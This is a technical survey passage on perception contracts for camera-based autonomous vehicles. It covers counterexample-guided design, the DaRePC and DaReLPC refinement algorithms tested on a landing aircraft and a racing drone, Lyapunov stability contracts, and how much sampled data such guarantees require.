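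The second test was an emergency brake for a car approaching traffic cones, with another car behind it. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones. When the estimate was above a threshold, the controller ignored its exact value and slowed the car to a moderate speed. The first threshold was 25 metres, but the network sometimes estimated less than that when the cones were much further away, so the car braked far too early and the car behind hit it. Some remaining failures occurred when a broken-down car had nearly the same colour as the cones. After 40 counterexamples, the threshold had fallen to 16.5 metres and the search found no more. In the learned model, the network can also miss the cones altogether beyond about 35 metres.

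The two kinds of counterexample carry different information. Gurobi's pair comes from the formula and the car's equations, and the camera may never produce it. It shrinks the set of allowed estimates. A failing drive contains estimates that the module really gave, and it enlarges the set of errors that the controller has to tolerate. (Li and colleagues take another route for their landing aircraft and refine the conditions under which the contract has to hold.)

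Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. They also model the error as zero wherever no failing drive has supplied data, so a controller can pass the design step by relying on the camera in untested states, and only the next search can expose this. However, their controller does cope with the errors found so far, while Perceptor can return a provably safe contract that the real module keeps breaking.

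## Refining the contract and the operating conditions for automatic landing

When a safety proof fails, Perceptor rewrites the contract, and Ghosh and colleagues redesign the controller. Li and colleagues instead narrow the operating conditions. Their algorithm, DaRePC ("data and requirement guided perception contract"), keeps the perception module and the controller unchanged and removes the environments in which perception errs most, until the proof succeeds for the rest. They applied it to a landing aircraft (AutoLand) and a racing drone (DroneRace).

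DaRePC returns a contract and the environments it covers. Engineers call such a range of conditions the operating design domain. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency defines it as the conditions in which an AI component "is specifically designed to function as intended" (quoted in Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*).

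### The loop, line by line

An engineer gives DaRePC a set of starting states, a range of environments, a safety requirement that may change over time, and one nominal environment in which the system stays safe when it begins in at least one of those states. The algorithm keeps a queue of sets of starting states that it still has to resolve.

1. Let E be the full range of environments, and put the whole set of starting states in the queue.
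2. Fit a contract M to samples drawn under E, using LearnContract.
3. Take a starting set from the queue and compute its reachable set at every time step, with M in place of the perception module.
4. If the reachable set at some step lies entirely outside the safe states, stop and return this starting set and E as a counterexample.
5. If the reachable set at some step lies partly outside the safe states, split the starting set in two, put both halves in the queue, remove some environments from E and fit M again.
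6. If the reachable set stays inside the safe states at every step, go on to the next starting set.
7. When the queue is empty, return M and E.

The software over-estimates the reachable sets, but both definite verdicts remain valid because the true set is contained in the over-estimate. If the over-estimate lies entirely inside or entirely outside the safe states, so does the true set. The error does harm only in step 5, where it can exclude environments in which the vehicle was never in danger.

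Step 5 also splits the starting set and removes environments at the same time. Splitting narrows the reachable set, and removing environments shrinks the sets in the contract, so DaRePC may drop environments when a split alone would have been enough. Trying splits first would avoid this, but it takes much more computation when the state has many variables. Halving the range of every variable once gives 64 starting sets for a state with 6 variables and 4,096 for one with 12.

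The theory allows any choice of environments to remove, as long as the nominal one always stays and repeated removal shrinks the remaining set toward it. Mitra and colleagues give the same rule when they describe the loop as a general way to find operating design domains. In the landing experiment, Li and colleagues removed the environments in which the perceived values were far from the true ones, along with the samples taken in them.

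### Dropping the night images

We can work through the refinement loop by hand for the car whose state is a single number d, its offset in metres from the lane centre. Its camera's errors reach 0.2 + |d| metres. Suppose the largest errors come from night images, and daylight is the nominal environment. The car starts within 0.2 metres of the centre and has to stay in the lane, with |d| at most 1, for 20 steps.

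With the contract for day and night, the proof holds for only eight steps, as before. At d = 1, the contract allows a perceived offset of −0.2, which can move the car to 1.1, so after nine steps the reachable set extends from −1.1 to 1.1, partly outside the lane.

DaRePC splits the starting set at the centre line, drops the night images and fits again. The daylight errors are at most 0.2 + 0.6 × |d|. At d = 1, the lowest perceived offset is now 0.2, which takes the car to 0.9. A car at an offset d on the left moves to an offset between 0.2 × d − 0.1 and 0.8 × d + 0.1. If it starts at 0.2, its largest offset is 0.26 after one step and 0.31 after two, and this maximum approaches 0.5 without reaching it. Both halves pass, so the queue is empty and the proof succeeds. The proof holds for a drive of any length, because the next offset is at most 0.9 wherever the car is in the lane.

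The split did not help here, because with the first contract even a car that starts exactly at the centre can drift 10 centimetres per step and be outside the lane after eleven steps.

Now suppose the camera returns a value between −0.4 and −0.2 whenever the car is left of the centre, even in daylight. The car then moves 10 to 20 centimetres further left at every step. If it starts between 0.1 and 0.2, its offset after ten steps is between 1.1 and 2.2. The whole reachable set is outside the lane, so DaRePC returns these starts as a counterexample. This is a much stronger finding than one of Perceptor's harmful pairs because, if the contract conforms, every drive from these starts fails in every environment that is left in E.

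### When the loop is certain to finish

Li and colleagues prove that DaRePC is complete under four assumptions. It always stops, and it returns either a contract and a set of environments that satisfy the requirement or a genuine counterexample.

- **Full conformance.** Every output that the module produces under E lies in the contract.
- **Convergence of the contract.** As E closes in on the nominal environment, the set M(x) closes in on the one value that the module returns there.
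- **Convergence of the reachable sets.** As the starting set and E both shrink to a point, the computed sets shrink to a single trajectory.
- **Robustness.** The system satisfies the requirement with some room to spare, or violates it with some room to spare. In the first case, every state on every trajectory has a small ball around it that lies inside the safe states. In the second, some trajectory in the nominal environment passes through an unsafe state with a ball around it that lies entirely outside.

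The proof follows almost directly from these assumptions. Repeated splitting and shrinking makes the tube of computed reachable states around each trajectory arbitrarily thin. If the system is safe by some margin, the tube eventually lies within the safe states. If a trajectory is unsafe by some margin, the tube around it eventually lies entirely outside the safe states at the time of the violation. Robustness excludes borderline cases, such as a car whose largest offset is exactly 1. The car is safe, but a tube of any width around its path extends outside the lane, so DaRePC would keep refining forever.

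The theorem does not guarantee how many environments will remain, so a contract that covers only a tiny range around the nominal light counts as a success. If the assumptions hold, the nominal environment alone determines which of the two results DaRePC returns. Behaviour in the other environments affects only how much of E remains.

LearnContract does not satisfy the first assumption, because it deliberately excludes some of the module's outputs. A counterexample can then be false, since an estimate outside the contract might keep the vehicle safe. The second assumption fails if the regression has the wrong form. For example, a straight line fitted to a nonlinear module leaves residuals even when E contains a single environment. The second assumption also fails for the drone, because the output of its particle filter depends on earlier images too. The theorem suits AutoLand better, because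 its module is deterministic once the state and the light are fixed.

### Starts that passed under an older contract

DaRePC never rechecks a set of starting states that it has settled, although later rounds replace the contract. Suppose it clears the left half of the starting states in round 2 and then refits M three times because of the right half. The final contract is never checked on the left half. Li and colleagues nevertheless state, as a separate theorem, that the final contract satisfies the requirement from all the starting states.

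The theorem holds if the sets of each new contract lie inside those of the previous contract. The old contract then also allows every trajectory that the new one allows, so the earlier proof covers it. But LearnContract fits both the centre and the radius from scratch, so the new sets need not lie inside the old ones.

For example, suppose the camera's errors are spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3 metres by day, and between 0.1 and 0.7 by night, with equally many samples of each. The fitted centre is 0.2 metres above the true value, and a radius of 0.44 covers 90 per cent of the samples, so the contract allows errors from −0.24 to 0.64. Without the night samples, the centre moves to the true value and a radius of 0.27 covers 90 per cent, so the contract allows errors from −0.27 to 0.27. The new interval is much narrower, but it extends 3 centimetres further at the lower end. A car on the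 left of the lane is most at risk from negative errors, so a start that only just passed under the old contract could fail under the new one.

Li and colleagues tested nesting on three contracts, fitted to a fixed set of landing samples after 0, 3 and 6 rounds of shrinking. The sets after six rounds lay inside those after three, which lay inside the original ones, and all of them contained the module's output in nominal light. The later contracts also covered a larger share of their samples. Higher coverage makes sets wider, so a looser target does not explain the nesting. However, the test compares only three contracts, all from the same data, while the full runs took 12 rounds for the aircraft and 23 for the drone.

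A final check would remove the doubt with little extra computation. Once the queue is empty, one can recompute the reachable sets of all the settled starts with the final contract and put any starts that fail back in the queue. Another remedy is to intersect each new contract with all the earlier ones, which guarantees that the sets are nested. One would then have to measure conformance again, because the intersection excludes every estimate that any of the contracts excluded.

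### AutoLand

AutoLand is meant for airports without an instrument landing system, the expensive radio equipment that guides aircraft to the runway. In its perception pipeline, a front camera takes an image, a neural network called U-Net finds key points of the runway in it, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position and direction from the points' locations in the image and on the ground.

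The state has six variables: three for position, plus yaw (where the nose points, left or right), pitch (up or down) and speed. Perception estimates all of them except speed. The controller follows a reference path that begins 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres and descends at 3 degrees. The aircraft flies at 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour), well below the landing speed of a light aircraft. If it leaves the shrinking boxes around this path, it has to break off the landing and try again.

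Li and colleagues varied the ambient light in the simulated scene from 0.2 to 1.2 on the simulator's scale, and the angle of the sun, which they represented with a spotlight, from −0.1 to 0.6 radians (about −6 to 34 degrees). The nominal environment has a light level of 1.0 and a sun angle of 0. They mention a similar analysis with fog and rain but do not present it. They computed the reachable sets with the software library Verse.

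The first set of starting positions was 10 metres long, 10 metres wide and 4 metres high. DaRePC found a contract after 12 rounds of refinement, with a conformance of 92.4 per cent on the samples. The environments that remained after refinement form an irregular region.

| Ambient light | Sun angle | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | most angles | DaRePC removed many environments |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 14° to 23° | Perception is reliable, because the sun makes up for the dim light |
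| 0.95 to 1.1 | 14° to 23° | Perception is poor, because glare makes the runway too bright for the network to find the key points |
| Above 1.15 | most angles | DaRePC removed many environments |

The glare region surprised the researchers, because its ambient light is close to nominal. Tests that varied only the ambient light at the nominal sun angle, or only the sun angle in dim light, would have missed it.

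They then simulated 30 landings from random starts under random conditions inside the surviving region. All 30 met the requirement, though one left the computed reachable sets, which can happen when a contract doesn't cover every estimate. At 95 per cent confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent. In the removed environments, 8 out of 10 simulated landings violated the requirement. At the same confidence, at least about half of all landings there would fail, so most of the removal was justified. The other two landings were safe, even though the contract excludes their conditions.

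The conformance guarantee needs a correction for the number of attempts. The 0.1 per cent chance that the sample overstates a contract's conformance by more than the margin applies to a single fit. DaRePC fitted 13 contracts here and kept the one that passed the proof, and a contract is more likely to pass if its sets came out too small. The chance of such an overstatement in at least one of the 13 fits can be as high as 1.3 per cent. Keeping the total at 0.1 per cent would take about 47,400 samples per fit, whereas Li and colleagues used 40,000.

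### Starts that cannot land

The second starting set contains the first one and is 30 times larger. It spans 30 metres along the approach and 40 metres in height, and its other ranges are the same. This time DaRePC split the starts 5 times and shrank the environments 8 times, then returned a counterexample. The two counts can differ because every failure in the queue shrinks the shared set of environments, while each starting set is split separately. Li and colleagues ran 30 simulations from the reported starts and conditions, and all of them violated the requirement.

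Because the smaller set passed in nominal light, the failing starts are probably too high, too low, or too far forward or back along the approach. Perception may not be the cause, because the published controller corrects height slowly. If an aircraft is 20 metres too high, the controller steepens the descent by only about 1 degree. Even with exact estimates, the aircraft is still about 7 metres too high after 100 seconds, when it has covered more than 40 per cent of the way. This calculation assumes that height changes in proportion to speed, a factor the printed equation omits, presumably by mistake. If the boxes shrink faster than the controller corrects the height, no camera can keep the aircraft inside them. Running the same starts with true values instead of estimates would show whether the controller or the camera is at fault.

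DaRePC stops at the first counterexample and leaves the rest of the queue undecided, so the engineer doesn't learn the full range of safe starts. One could set the failing starts aside and let the loop continue. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does this from the beginning by dividing the starting set into equal cells and checking each one separately. For every cell, it first looks for a failure by simulating many sampled starts, with a model in place of the camera and the network. It also computes reachable sets and refines them where they are too coarse. The result is a map of safe and unsafe starts, although its guarantee depends on how accurate the model is.

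DaRePC's use of a common set of environments, E, has a related drawback. If landings from one corner of the starting set fail in dim light, the algorithm removes dim light for all starts, including those from which the aircraft could land in it. Keeping a separate E for each starting set would avoid this, and the operating design domain could then allow dimmer light for aircraft that begin their approach close to the reference path.

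### DroneRace

The second vehicle is a custom-built quadrotor that has to fly through a series of gates in a laboratory. Its 12 state variables describe its position, velocity, three angles and their rates of change. The camera supplies only the position and the yaw angle, because onboard accelerometers measure roll and pitch directly. To meet the safety requirement, the quadrotor must stay inside a tube that runs through the gates.

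Li and colleagues ran the real drone's flight software in a simulator built with neural radiance fields, which learn a three-dimensional scene from photographs and can then render it from any position. This let them vary the fog from 0 (clear) to 1 (heavy) and the light from −1 (dark) to 0 (bright). The nominal environment, clear and bright, is a corner of this range, so shrinking the range can only move it towards those conditions.

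The researchers aimed for a conformance of only 70 per cent and took the samples along the planned path. After 23 rounds of shrinking, DaRePC proved the drone safe for a region around the nominal environment, with a measured conformance of 72.4 per cent. All 20 simulated flights inside this region were safe and stayed within the computed reachable sets. Of 20 flights outside it, 19 violated the requirement.

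The 19 failures are good evidence that fog and darkness endanger this drone. The proof is narrow because the starting positions fill a cube with sides of only 2 centimetres and the contract leaves out more than a quarter of the sampled estimates. The correction for repeated fitting is also much larger than for the aircraft. With 24 contracts and a 1 per cent chance of error for each, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 24 per cent. Bringing it back to 1 per cent would take about 9,700 samples per fit instead of 5,760.

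### The cost of narrowing the conditions

An engineer can make a failing proof succeed by lowering the target conformance or by removing environments. Both make the sets smaller, but removing environments is easier to justify, because a pilot can see fog and know when the sun will be low behind the runway, while nobody can tell in flight whether the current estimate is one of the 10 or 30 per cent that the contract leaves out.

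Removing difficult conditions makes the conformance figure harder to interpret, because it raises the figure without any improvement in the camera, as it did in the nesting test. That test lost 22 per cent of its samples in six rounds. At the same pace, the 12 rounds of the main experiment would have removed more than 40 per cent of the original range. The 92.4 per cent conformance on the remaining conditions should be read alongside this estimate.

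DaRePC may also remove the wrong conditions, because it shrinks E when the safety proof fails but removes the conditions with the largest perception error first. Suppose that the camera of the one-number car returns 2.2 times the true offset in fog and −0.1 times the true offset at dusk. At d = 1, the error is 1.2 metres in fog and 1.1 metres at dusk, so DaRePC removes fog first. But in fog the car steers harder and moves to −0.1, while at dusk it moves to 1.05 and leaves the lane. The proof still fails, so DaRePC removes dusk as well, leaving only clear daylight. If it had removed dusk first, one contract could have covered both daylight and fog. Ranking the environments by how often their estimates fall outside the tolerable sets would prevent this.

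The surviving region is also hard to write as a list of ranges, which is how designers often state an operating design domain. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a collection of data sets for landing systems, limits the approach to between 6,000 and 280 metres before the runway threshold, the sideways angle to 3 degrees either way and the glide angle to between 1.8 and 5.2 degrees. Fixed ranges like these form a box, but *LARD 2.0* also lets the ranges for yaw and roll depend on the distance. AutoLand's surviving light conditions don't form a box. The smallest box that contains the nominal environment and the point with a light level of 0.5 and a sun angle of 0.3 radians, where perception is reliable, also contains a light level of 1.0 at the same sun angle, which is in the middle of the glare.

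Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, warn of the same problem with convex hulls, the smallest shapes without dents that enclose a set of points. Their alternative places a smooth bump on every condition known to belong to the domain, combines the bumps into a total that never exceeds 1, and counts a condition as inside if its total is above a threshold. If a condition known to lie outside is also above the threshold, they narrow the bumps nearest to it until it no longer is. The environments that DaRePC keeps could serve as the conditions known to be inside, and those it removes as the conditions known to be outside.

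The boundary of E protects an aircraft only if a monitor checks it in flight. The proof assumes that the environment stays in E for the whole approach, which takes almost four minutes at AutoLand's speed, and a cloud can uncover the sun in that time. Aircraft have no instrument that measures ambient light on the simulator's scale, so a monitor would need the boundary expressed in quantities it can measure, such as the brightness or contrast of the image. Dario and colleagues describe domains defined by the environment and domains defined by the image, and note that the limits for the system don't always match the limits for the network. They add that a monitor for the operating design domain may miss network failures inside it. AutoLand's contract permits such failures, because it covers only about nine in ten estimates even in the conditions it accepts.

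DaRePC can only exclude conditions described by the parameters its users chose to vary. AutoLand's two parameters don't include a wet runway or a scratched lens, so the region DaRePC found sets no limits on either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only if the conditions in service follow the same distribution as the samples. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* said in 2025 that nobody had studied perception contracts when the visual distribution changes. Its method uses data from the new environment to estimate the probability that the old model still applies, so the guarantee weakens gradually instead of ending at a fixed boundary.

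The removed conditions remain dangerous, and an aircraft that meets them still needs a way to respond. Retraining the network on images with glare might restore part of the operating range, but the refinement loop would then have to run again. Miao and colleagues try to keep the difficult conditions by correcting the perception estimates while the vehicle drives. They tested the correction on 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios, in various weather, in which a car without it had violated its safety requirement. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them, and the corrected drives took 2.8 per cent longer on average.

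## Contracts that guarantee stability on a landing approach

DaRePC proved that an aircraft starting in a small region stays inside a series of boxes on its way to the runway. The proof does not cover an aircraft that a gust pushes out of those boxes. In 2025, Li and colleagues introduced Lyapunov perception contracts, which require an aircraft that is off its approach path to return to it.

### What stability adds to staying within bounds

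A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to every state, and this number falls along every path the system can take until the system reaches a target set. For a marble rolling in a bowl, the total energy is such a function, because friction reduces it until the marble rests at the bottom. A system with a Lyapunov function is asymptotically stable with respect to the target set, meaning its distance from the set tends to zero wherever it starts. Staying within bounds is a weaker requirement, since a car can meet it while swinging from one edge of its lane to the other forever.

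For the one-number car, V can be the distance |d| from the centre line. V is certain to fall only where the camera's error is smaller than |d|, which is also the limit under the strict requirement |d'| ≤ |d|. The allowed error shrinks to zero at the centre line, so the target set needs a positive width.

| Largest camera error | V must fall when | Smallest provable target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 everywhere | \|d\| is above 0.4 | within 0.4 of the centre |
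| 0.2 + 0.6 × \|d\| (daylight) | \|d\| is above 0.5 | within 0.5 of the centre |
| 0.2 + \|d\| (day and night) | never | none |

If a gust pushes the car out to an offset of 0.9 in daylight, its offset is at most 0.82 after one step, 0.76 after two, and less than 0.6 after seven. The reachable-set proof for starts within 0.2 of the centre covers only offsets up to 0.5, so it does not apply to this car. A proof that the lane is an invariant does apply, but it shows only that the car stays in the lane, not that it returns to the centre.

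Gentler steering does not help if the target has to be narrower than the camera's error allows. With a steering factor k between 0 and 1 in place of 0.5, the largest possible offset is (1 − k) × |d| + k × r, which still approaches r, but more slowly for smaller k. The engineer has to improve the estimate, exclude the conditions that cause the large errors, or accept a wider target.

### The contract and its theorem

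Li and colleagues work in continuous time, so f now gives the rate at which the state changes, with the controller included. A Lyapunov perception contract M must conform to the module in the same sense as any other perception contract. Here, M is correct when a chosen function V is a Lyapunov function, with respect to a target set X\*, for the system that may receive any value in M(x).

This condition relies on a known theorem about systems whose next movement is not fully determined. It has four assumptions:

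1. The target set is closed, bounded and not empty.
2. V is smooth, and there is a number c such that V is at most c inside the target set and greater than c outside it.
3. A continuous function W is zero on the target set and positive everywhere else.
4. In every state x, and for every perceived value in M(x), V changes at a rate of at most −W(x).

W sets a minimum rate at which V falls. Without it, V could level off before the system reached the target. If M conforms, the fourth assumption covers every output of the real module, so the real system is stable too.

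### Finding the conditions in which the proof holds

The DaReLPC algorithm searches for the contract and the operating conditions together. It works only when a finite list of numbers, such as light level and sun angle, can describe the environment, although each number may vary continuously.

1. Start with the full range E of environments and fit a contract M with LearnContract.
2. Divide the region of interest in the state space into a fine grid.
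3. For each cell, compute an upper limit on the rate of change of V over all states in the cell and all perceived values that M allows there.
4. If the limit is negative in every cell outside the target set, return M and E.
5. Otherwise, shrink E towards a nominal environment, fit M again and return to the third step.

The third step uses CROWN, a tool that encloses each non-linear function between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the whole formula. The resulting upper bound can be too high, particularly in large cells, and the algorithm then removes environments even though a finer grid might have been enough.

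DaReLPC checks the whole region with the current contract in every round. This closes a gap in DaRePC, which never rechecked starting states that had passed under an older contract. But DaReLPC cannot return a counterexample, and its loop never ends if the check fails even in the nominal environment.

Li and colleagues prove that anything the algorithm returns is a Lyapunov perception contract. Strictly, this result requires full conformance, which LearnContract does not provide. They also state that the algorithm is complete if the system is stable in the nominal environment. That assumption is not quite sufficient, because the chosen V must also prove stability, and some choices of V fail to do so even when the system is stable.

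The guarantee has the same gap as the one for the lane-keeping car, because the aircraft can leave the grid while V falls. To close the gap, an engineer has to find a value of V such that every state with a lower V lies on the grid, and accept only starting states with a V below that value.

### Landing in simulated scenes and Google Earth images

The test system was again AutoLand, with the same approach path, but Li and colleagues changed the model. The state is now the aircraft's position and three angles, and the camera estimates only the position because gyroscopes measure the angles. The target set comes from a requirement that the aircraft be within 3.6 metres of its reference point, which moves down the path.

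They used images from the Gazebo simulator, with the same ranges of ambient light and sun angle as in the DaRePC experiment, and Google Earth views of Heathrow and O'Hare airports. In the Google Earth views, they varied the light level from 0.6 to 1 and the snow level from 0 to 0.4, with an unaltered, snow-free view as the nominal condition.

DaReLPC found a contract and a set of operating conditions for both sources, and Li and colleagues report that the system is stable in these conditions. The accepted conditions form non-convex sets, so a condition halfway between two accepted ones may be unsafe. In the Google Earth test, the nominal condition is at a corner of the range, and every other condition is darker or snowier. The test therefore does not include bright sun on snow, although glare unexpectedly caused poor perception in the earlier simulations.

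### An aircraft flying parallel to its path

The function V that Li and colleagues chose for the landing is

V = ½ × (x² + y² + z²) + 5 × (1 − cos φ) + 5 × (1 − cos θ) + 5 × (1 − cos ψ).

Here x, y and z are the forward, sideways and vertical distances in metres from the reference point, and φ, θ and ψ are the errors in roll, pitch and yaw. The target set contains all states where V is at most 6.48, which is half of 3.6². Outside this set, V must fall by at least 0.001 per second.

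The controller changes the speed by 4 metres per second for every metre that the aircraft appears to be ahead of or behind the reference point, and it steers against the sideways and vertical errors. Writing x̂, ŷ and ẑ for the estimates, V then changes at a rate of approximately

−4 × x × x̂ − 25 × (sin² φ + sin² θ + sin² ψ) + 10 × sin ψ × cos θ × (y − ŷ) − 10 × sin θ × (z − ẑ).

The first term behaves like the car described by one number. It is negative as long as x̂ has the same sign as x, so the allowed error forwards or backwards equals the distance from the reference point.

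The theorem requires V to fall, but V can stay constant when the aircraft is to one side of the path. Suppose the aircraft is 10 metres to the left of the path, level with the reference point, and flies parallel to the path at the reference speed. Then x and all three angles are zero, and V stays constant at that moment whatever the camera returns.

With perfect estimates this does no harm, because the controller turns the aircraft towards the path a moment later and V starts to fall. LaSalle's extension of Lyapunov's theorem covers such cases, but it requires that V never rise, and an error in the sideways estimate can make V rise. If the estimate is wrong by half a metre in the bad direction, V rises for every heading error between 0 and 11.5 degrees on one side, by up to 0.25 per second. The same happens 50 metres from the path as 5 metres from it, because y appears in the formula only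 in y − ŷ.

With these formulas, the check would fail in any lighting on a grid that includes such states, so the reported proofs can hold only if the checked region excluded those states or the software used a different function. The landing system may well be stable, but this V cannot be used to prove it. Adding a small multiple of y × sin ψ to V might fix this. In parallel flight, the added term changes at a rate proportional to −y × ŷ, so V falls whenever the camera-based estimate ŷ is on the correct side of the path.

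The target set also allows large heading errors. An aircraft at its reference point is in the set even if it points 107 degrees away from the runway. A grid that covers only moderate heading errors therefore can't contain the whole target set, so the gap at the edge of the grid remains.

### How the proof compares with reachable sets

| | Reachable sets | Lyapunov function |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer adds to the model | Starting set and duration | V and the target set |
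| What the software computes | Sets of states, step by step | One inequality per grid cell |
| Main source of looseness | Over-estimates build up over time | Bounds are loose in large cells |
| What the proof covers | Flights from the given starts | Return to the path from any covered state |
| Time of arrival | Follows from the sets | Only if V falls at a known rate |

Both methods need formulas for the controller and the dynamics. The Lyapunov proof also needs a good Lyapunov function V, and Li and colleagues suggest starting from the one for the controller with perfect estimates. The parallel flight shows why that first guess may need changing.

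The two proofs also scale differently, because the one that uses reachable sets does not need a grid over the six state variables. With ten slices per variable, that grid has a million cells, and with twenty it has 64 million.

An aircraft may land before a guarantee of long-run stability has had enough effect. If V falls by 0.001 per second, it falls by only 0.23 over the 230-second approach. That rate alone guarantees that an aircraft will be within the 3.6 metres at touchdown only if it starts within about 3.66 metres. To bring it in from 10 metres within 100 seconds, V would have to fall by an average of 0.44 per second. An engineer could require this rate instead of 0.001, since the limits that CROWN computes for each cell could establish it.

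A fixed target also requires the camera to be most accurate where the runway is furthest away. At 2.3 kilometres, an error of 0.1 degrees in the direction to the runway moves the estimated position by 4 metres, which is more than the whole target distance. The shrinking boxes in the DaRePC proof allow larger errors far from the runway. A target set that narrows along the path would combine this advantage with the guarantee of return.

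The simplified dynamics also limit the result. The model assumes that the aircraft carries out speed and turning-rate commands instantly. When the aircraft is aligned with the path but appears to be half a metre off to the side, the controller commands a turn of about 57 degrees per second. At 10 metres per second, this takes a bank angle of about 45 degrees. An aircraft that can't turn this fast doesn't follow the model, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

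Mitra and colleagues observe that solving for conformance and correctness together makes contracts more precise. DaReLPC fits the contract first and checks it afterwards. An engineer could instead compute, for each cell, the largest radius at which V still decreases, as Hsieh and colleagues did for the lane-keeping car. The camera would need to improve in the cells where its measured error exceeds this radius.

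### Later work

In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), perception errors keep the vehicle from settling exactly on its path, so the paper uses a Lyapunov-like argument to prove boundedness in mean square. This means that the expected squared deviation stays below a fixed limit. The paper recommends this kind of bound for safety-critical tasks in which the state must stay within a prescribed region at all times. But the bound applies to an average, so with a limit of 1 square metre, the deviation at a given moment may still exceed 2 metres with a probability of up to 25 per cent.

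A Lyapunov perception contract gives no guarantee once conditions leave the accepted set. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) presents a safe controller that adapts to measurements unlike those it was developed on. The controller uses a control barrier function, which keeps the system out of unsafe states but doesn't require it to converge to a path. In simulation, the controller safely operated a small racing car with laser sensors and a four-legged robot with a camera.

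*Abstract Rendering* (2025), by members of the landing team, computes upper and lower limits for every pixel over a set of camera positions, in scenes made of coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. When it is uncertain which blob is in front, the method has to allow for several front-to-back orders, and simply merging them makes the limits too loose. Mitra and co-workers followed this in 2025 with a paper on certified rendering when the scene itself is uncertain. These pixel limits could replace sampled images in a conformance check, but only for scenes that someone has modelled.

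*FalconWing* (2025) reports ten landings by a very light indoor aircraft that steered by camera. Researchers put powder on the landing gear to mark where it touched the runway, then replayed the ten starts in a simulator. In simulation, both the camera-based controller and one that received the true state landed every time. The average distance from the centre line was 0.37 metres with the camera and 0.15 metres with the true state.

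## Which states and conditions the data must cover

A Lyapunov proof needs the contract to hold throughout the region the proof covers, and a proof with reachable sets needs it to hold in every reachable state. A data set contains finitely many states, so almost all the states a proof covers lie between samples. An image taken 50 centimetres from the centre line in daylight shows what the camera returns at that offset in that light, but it gives no information about an offset of 51 centimetres unless some assumption links the two.

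Engineers can generalize from the samples in two ways. They can draw the samples at random and claim only that the contract holds for a certain share of new draws from the same distribution. Or they can assume that the perception error changes gradually with the state, so that each sample limits the error at nearby states.

### Random samples

If the claim is only that the contract holds for a certain share of images, the contract can leave out every image from one strip of the lane, as happened at the lane edge with the constant radius fitted at 90 per cent. The sample can also miss smaller patches entirely. If a lane-keeping cell has 300 images, there is a 5 per cent chance that none of them come from a patch that takes up 1 per cent of the cell. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one image from a patch, the sample size must be about three divided by the patch's share of the cell.

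### A covering calculation

With a limit on how fast the error changes, a few images can support a claim about every offset in the lane. Suppose the error changes by at most 2 centimetres for each centimetre that the car moves sideways. This number is the Lipschitz constant, or slope bound, of the error. An engineer takes ten images in the same light, at offsets of −0.9, −0.7 and so on up to 0.9 metres, and the largest error is 20 centimetres. Every offset in the lane is within 10 centimetres of an image, so the error anywhere is at most

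0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 metres.

The 40-centimetre band therefore conforms at every offset in that light. The claim has no exceptions and no probability attached.

Each image covers the states within a distance of (γ − R) / S, where R is the largest error in the sample, γ is the error that the contract allows and S is the slope bound. A steeper slope shrinks this distance, and each further state variable multiplies the number of images needed. The table applies when all variables have the same range and slope as the offset and distance is the largest difference in any one variable.

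| Slope bound | One variable | Two variables | Six variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 100 | 1 million |
| 20 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 trillion |

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, turned this reasoning into a design method. Their method requires the slope bound only near the training images and only for slopes measured from those images, which is weaker than requiring smoothness everywhere.

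### Why the slope is hard to know

The slope of the error depends on how the image changes when the camera moves and on how the module's output changes with the image. Either change can be abrupt. When the edge of a white marking crosses a pixel, a tiny movement of the car turns that pixel from grey to white. LaneNet identifies the pixels that belong to a marking, and the software then fits a curve to them. If LaneNet classifies a few distant pixels differently, the curve can bend.

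In an earlier example, a lane marking leaves the picture at an offset of 0.92 metres and the error jumps from 0.3 to 0.5 metres. Two images taken 10 centimetres apart, one on each side of the jump, give a slope of 2. At 1 centimetre apart the slope is 20, and at 1 millimetre it is 200. The slope therefore has no bound, but an engineer who stopped at 10 centimetres would have measured only 2, which would look harmless.

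Dean and colleagues estimate the slope from extra images around each training image and then add a margin. If Ŝ is the steepest slope in these images, the true value is at most

Ŝ × (1 + ε/τ) + L × ε/τ.

Here ε is the largest distance from any nearby state to an extra image, and L is the Lipschitz constant for any two states in the neighbourhood. The formula assumes that the steepest slope occurs at least τ away from the training image. With Ŝ = 2, ε = 1 centimetre and τ = 10 centimetres, the bound is 2.7 if L is 5, and 7.2 if L is 50. The engineer therefore needs L to bound the slope, but L is itself an unmeasured slope.

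The number of images needed also grows quickly with the number of variables. Covering a neighbourhood with a radius of 20 centimetres around each training image, at a spacing of ε = 1 centimetre, takes 20 extra images for one variable and 64 million for six.

Dean and colleagues concede that guarantees of this kind usually contain constants that nobody can measure in practice. Resampling the data doesn't help, because a resample can't contain a steeper slope than the steepest one already found. They also cite a requirement of billions of samples to guarantee 99.999 per cent reliability with tail measures that average over the worst cases.

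### Staying near the data

A bound near the training images is useful only if the vehicle stays near them. Suppose the only image for the one-number car was taken at the centre of the lane, where the error is 0.1 metres, and the error grows with offset at a slope of at most 0.5. The error at offset d is then at most 0.1 + 0.5 × |d|. When the car is within 0.2 metres of the centre, the error is at most 0.2, and the next offset is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. A car that starts within 0.2 metres of the centre therefore stays there, and the single image covers the whole drive under the same lighting.

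The argument fails at a slope of 1. If the camera's error is −1.1 × d, the camera makes no error at the centre, but the car moves outwards by 5 per cent at every step. Dean and colleagues prove the general result for linear systems with known dynamics, provided that the slope multiplied by the controller's sensitivity to perception errors stays below 1 by enough to allow for the training error and the distance between the planned path and the data. For a class of systems, they show that this condition cannot be relaxed, because an error function with exactly the critical slope makes the system lose stability.

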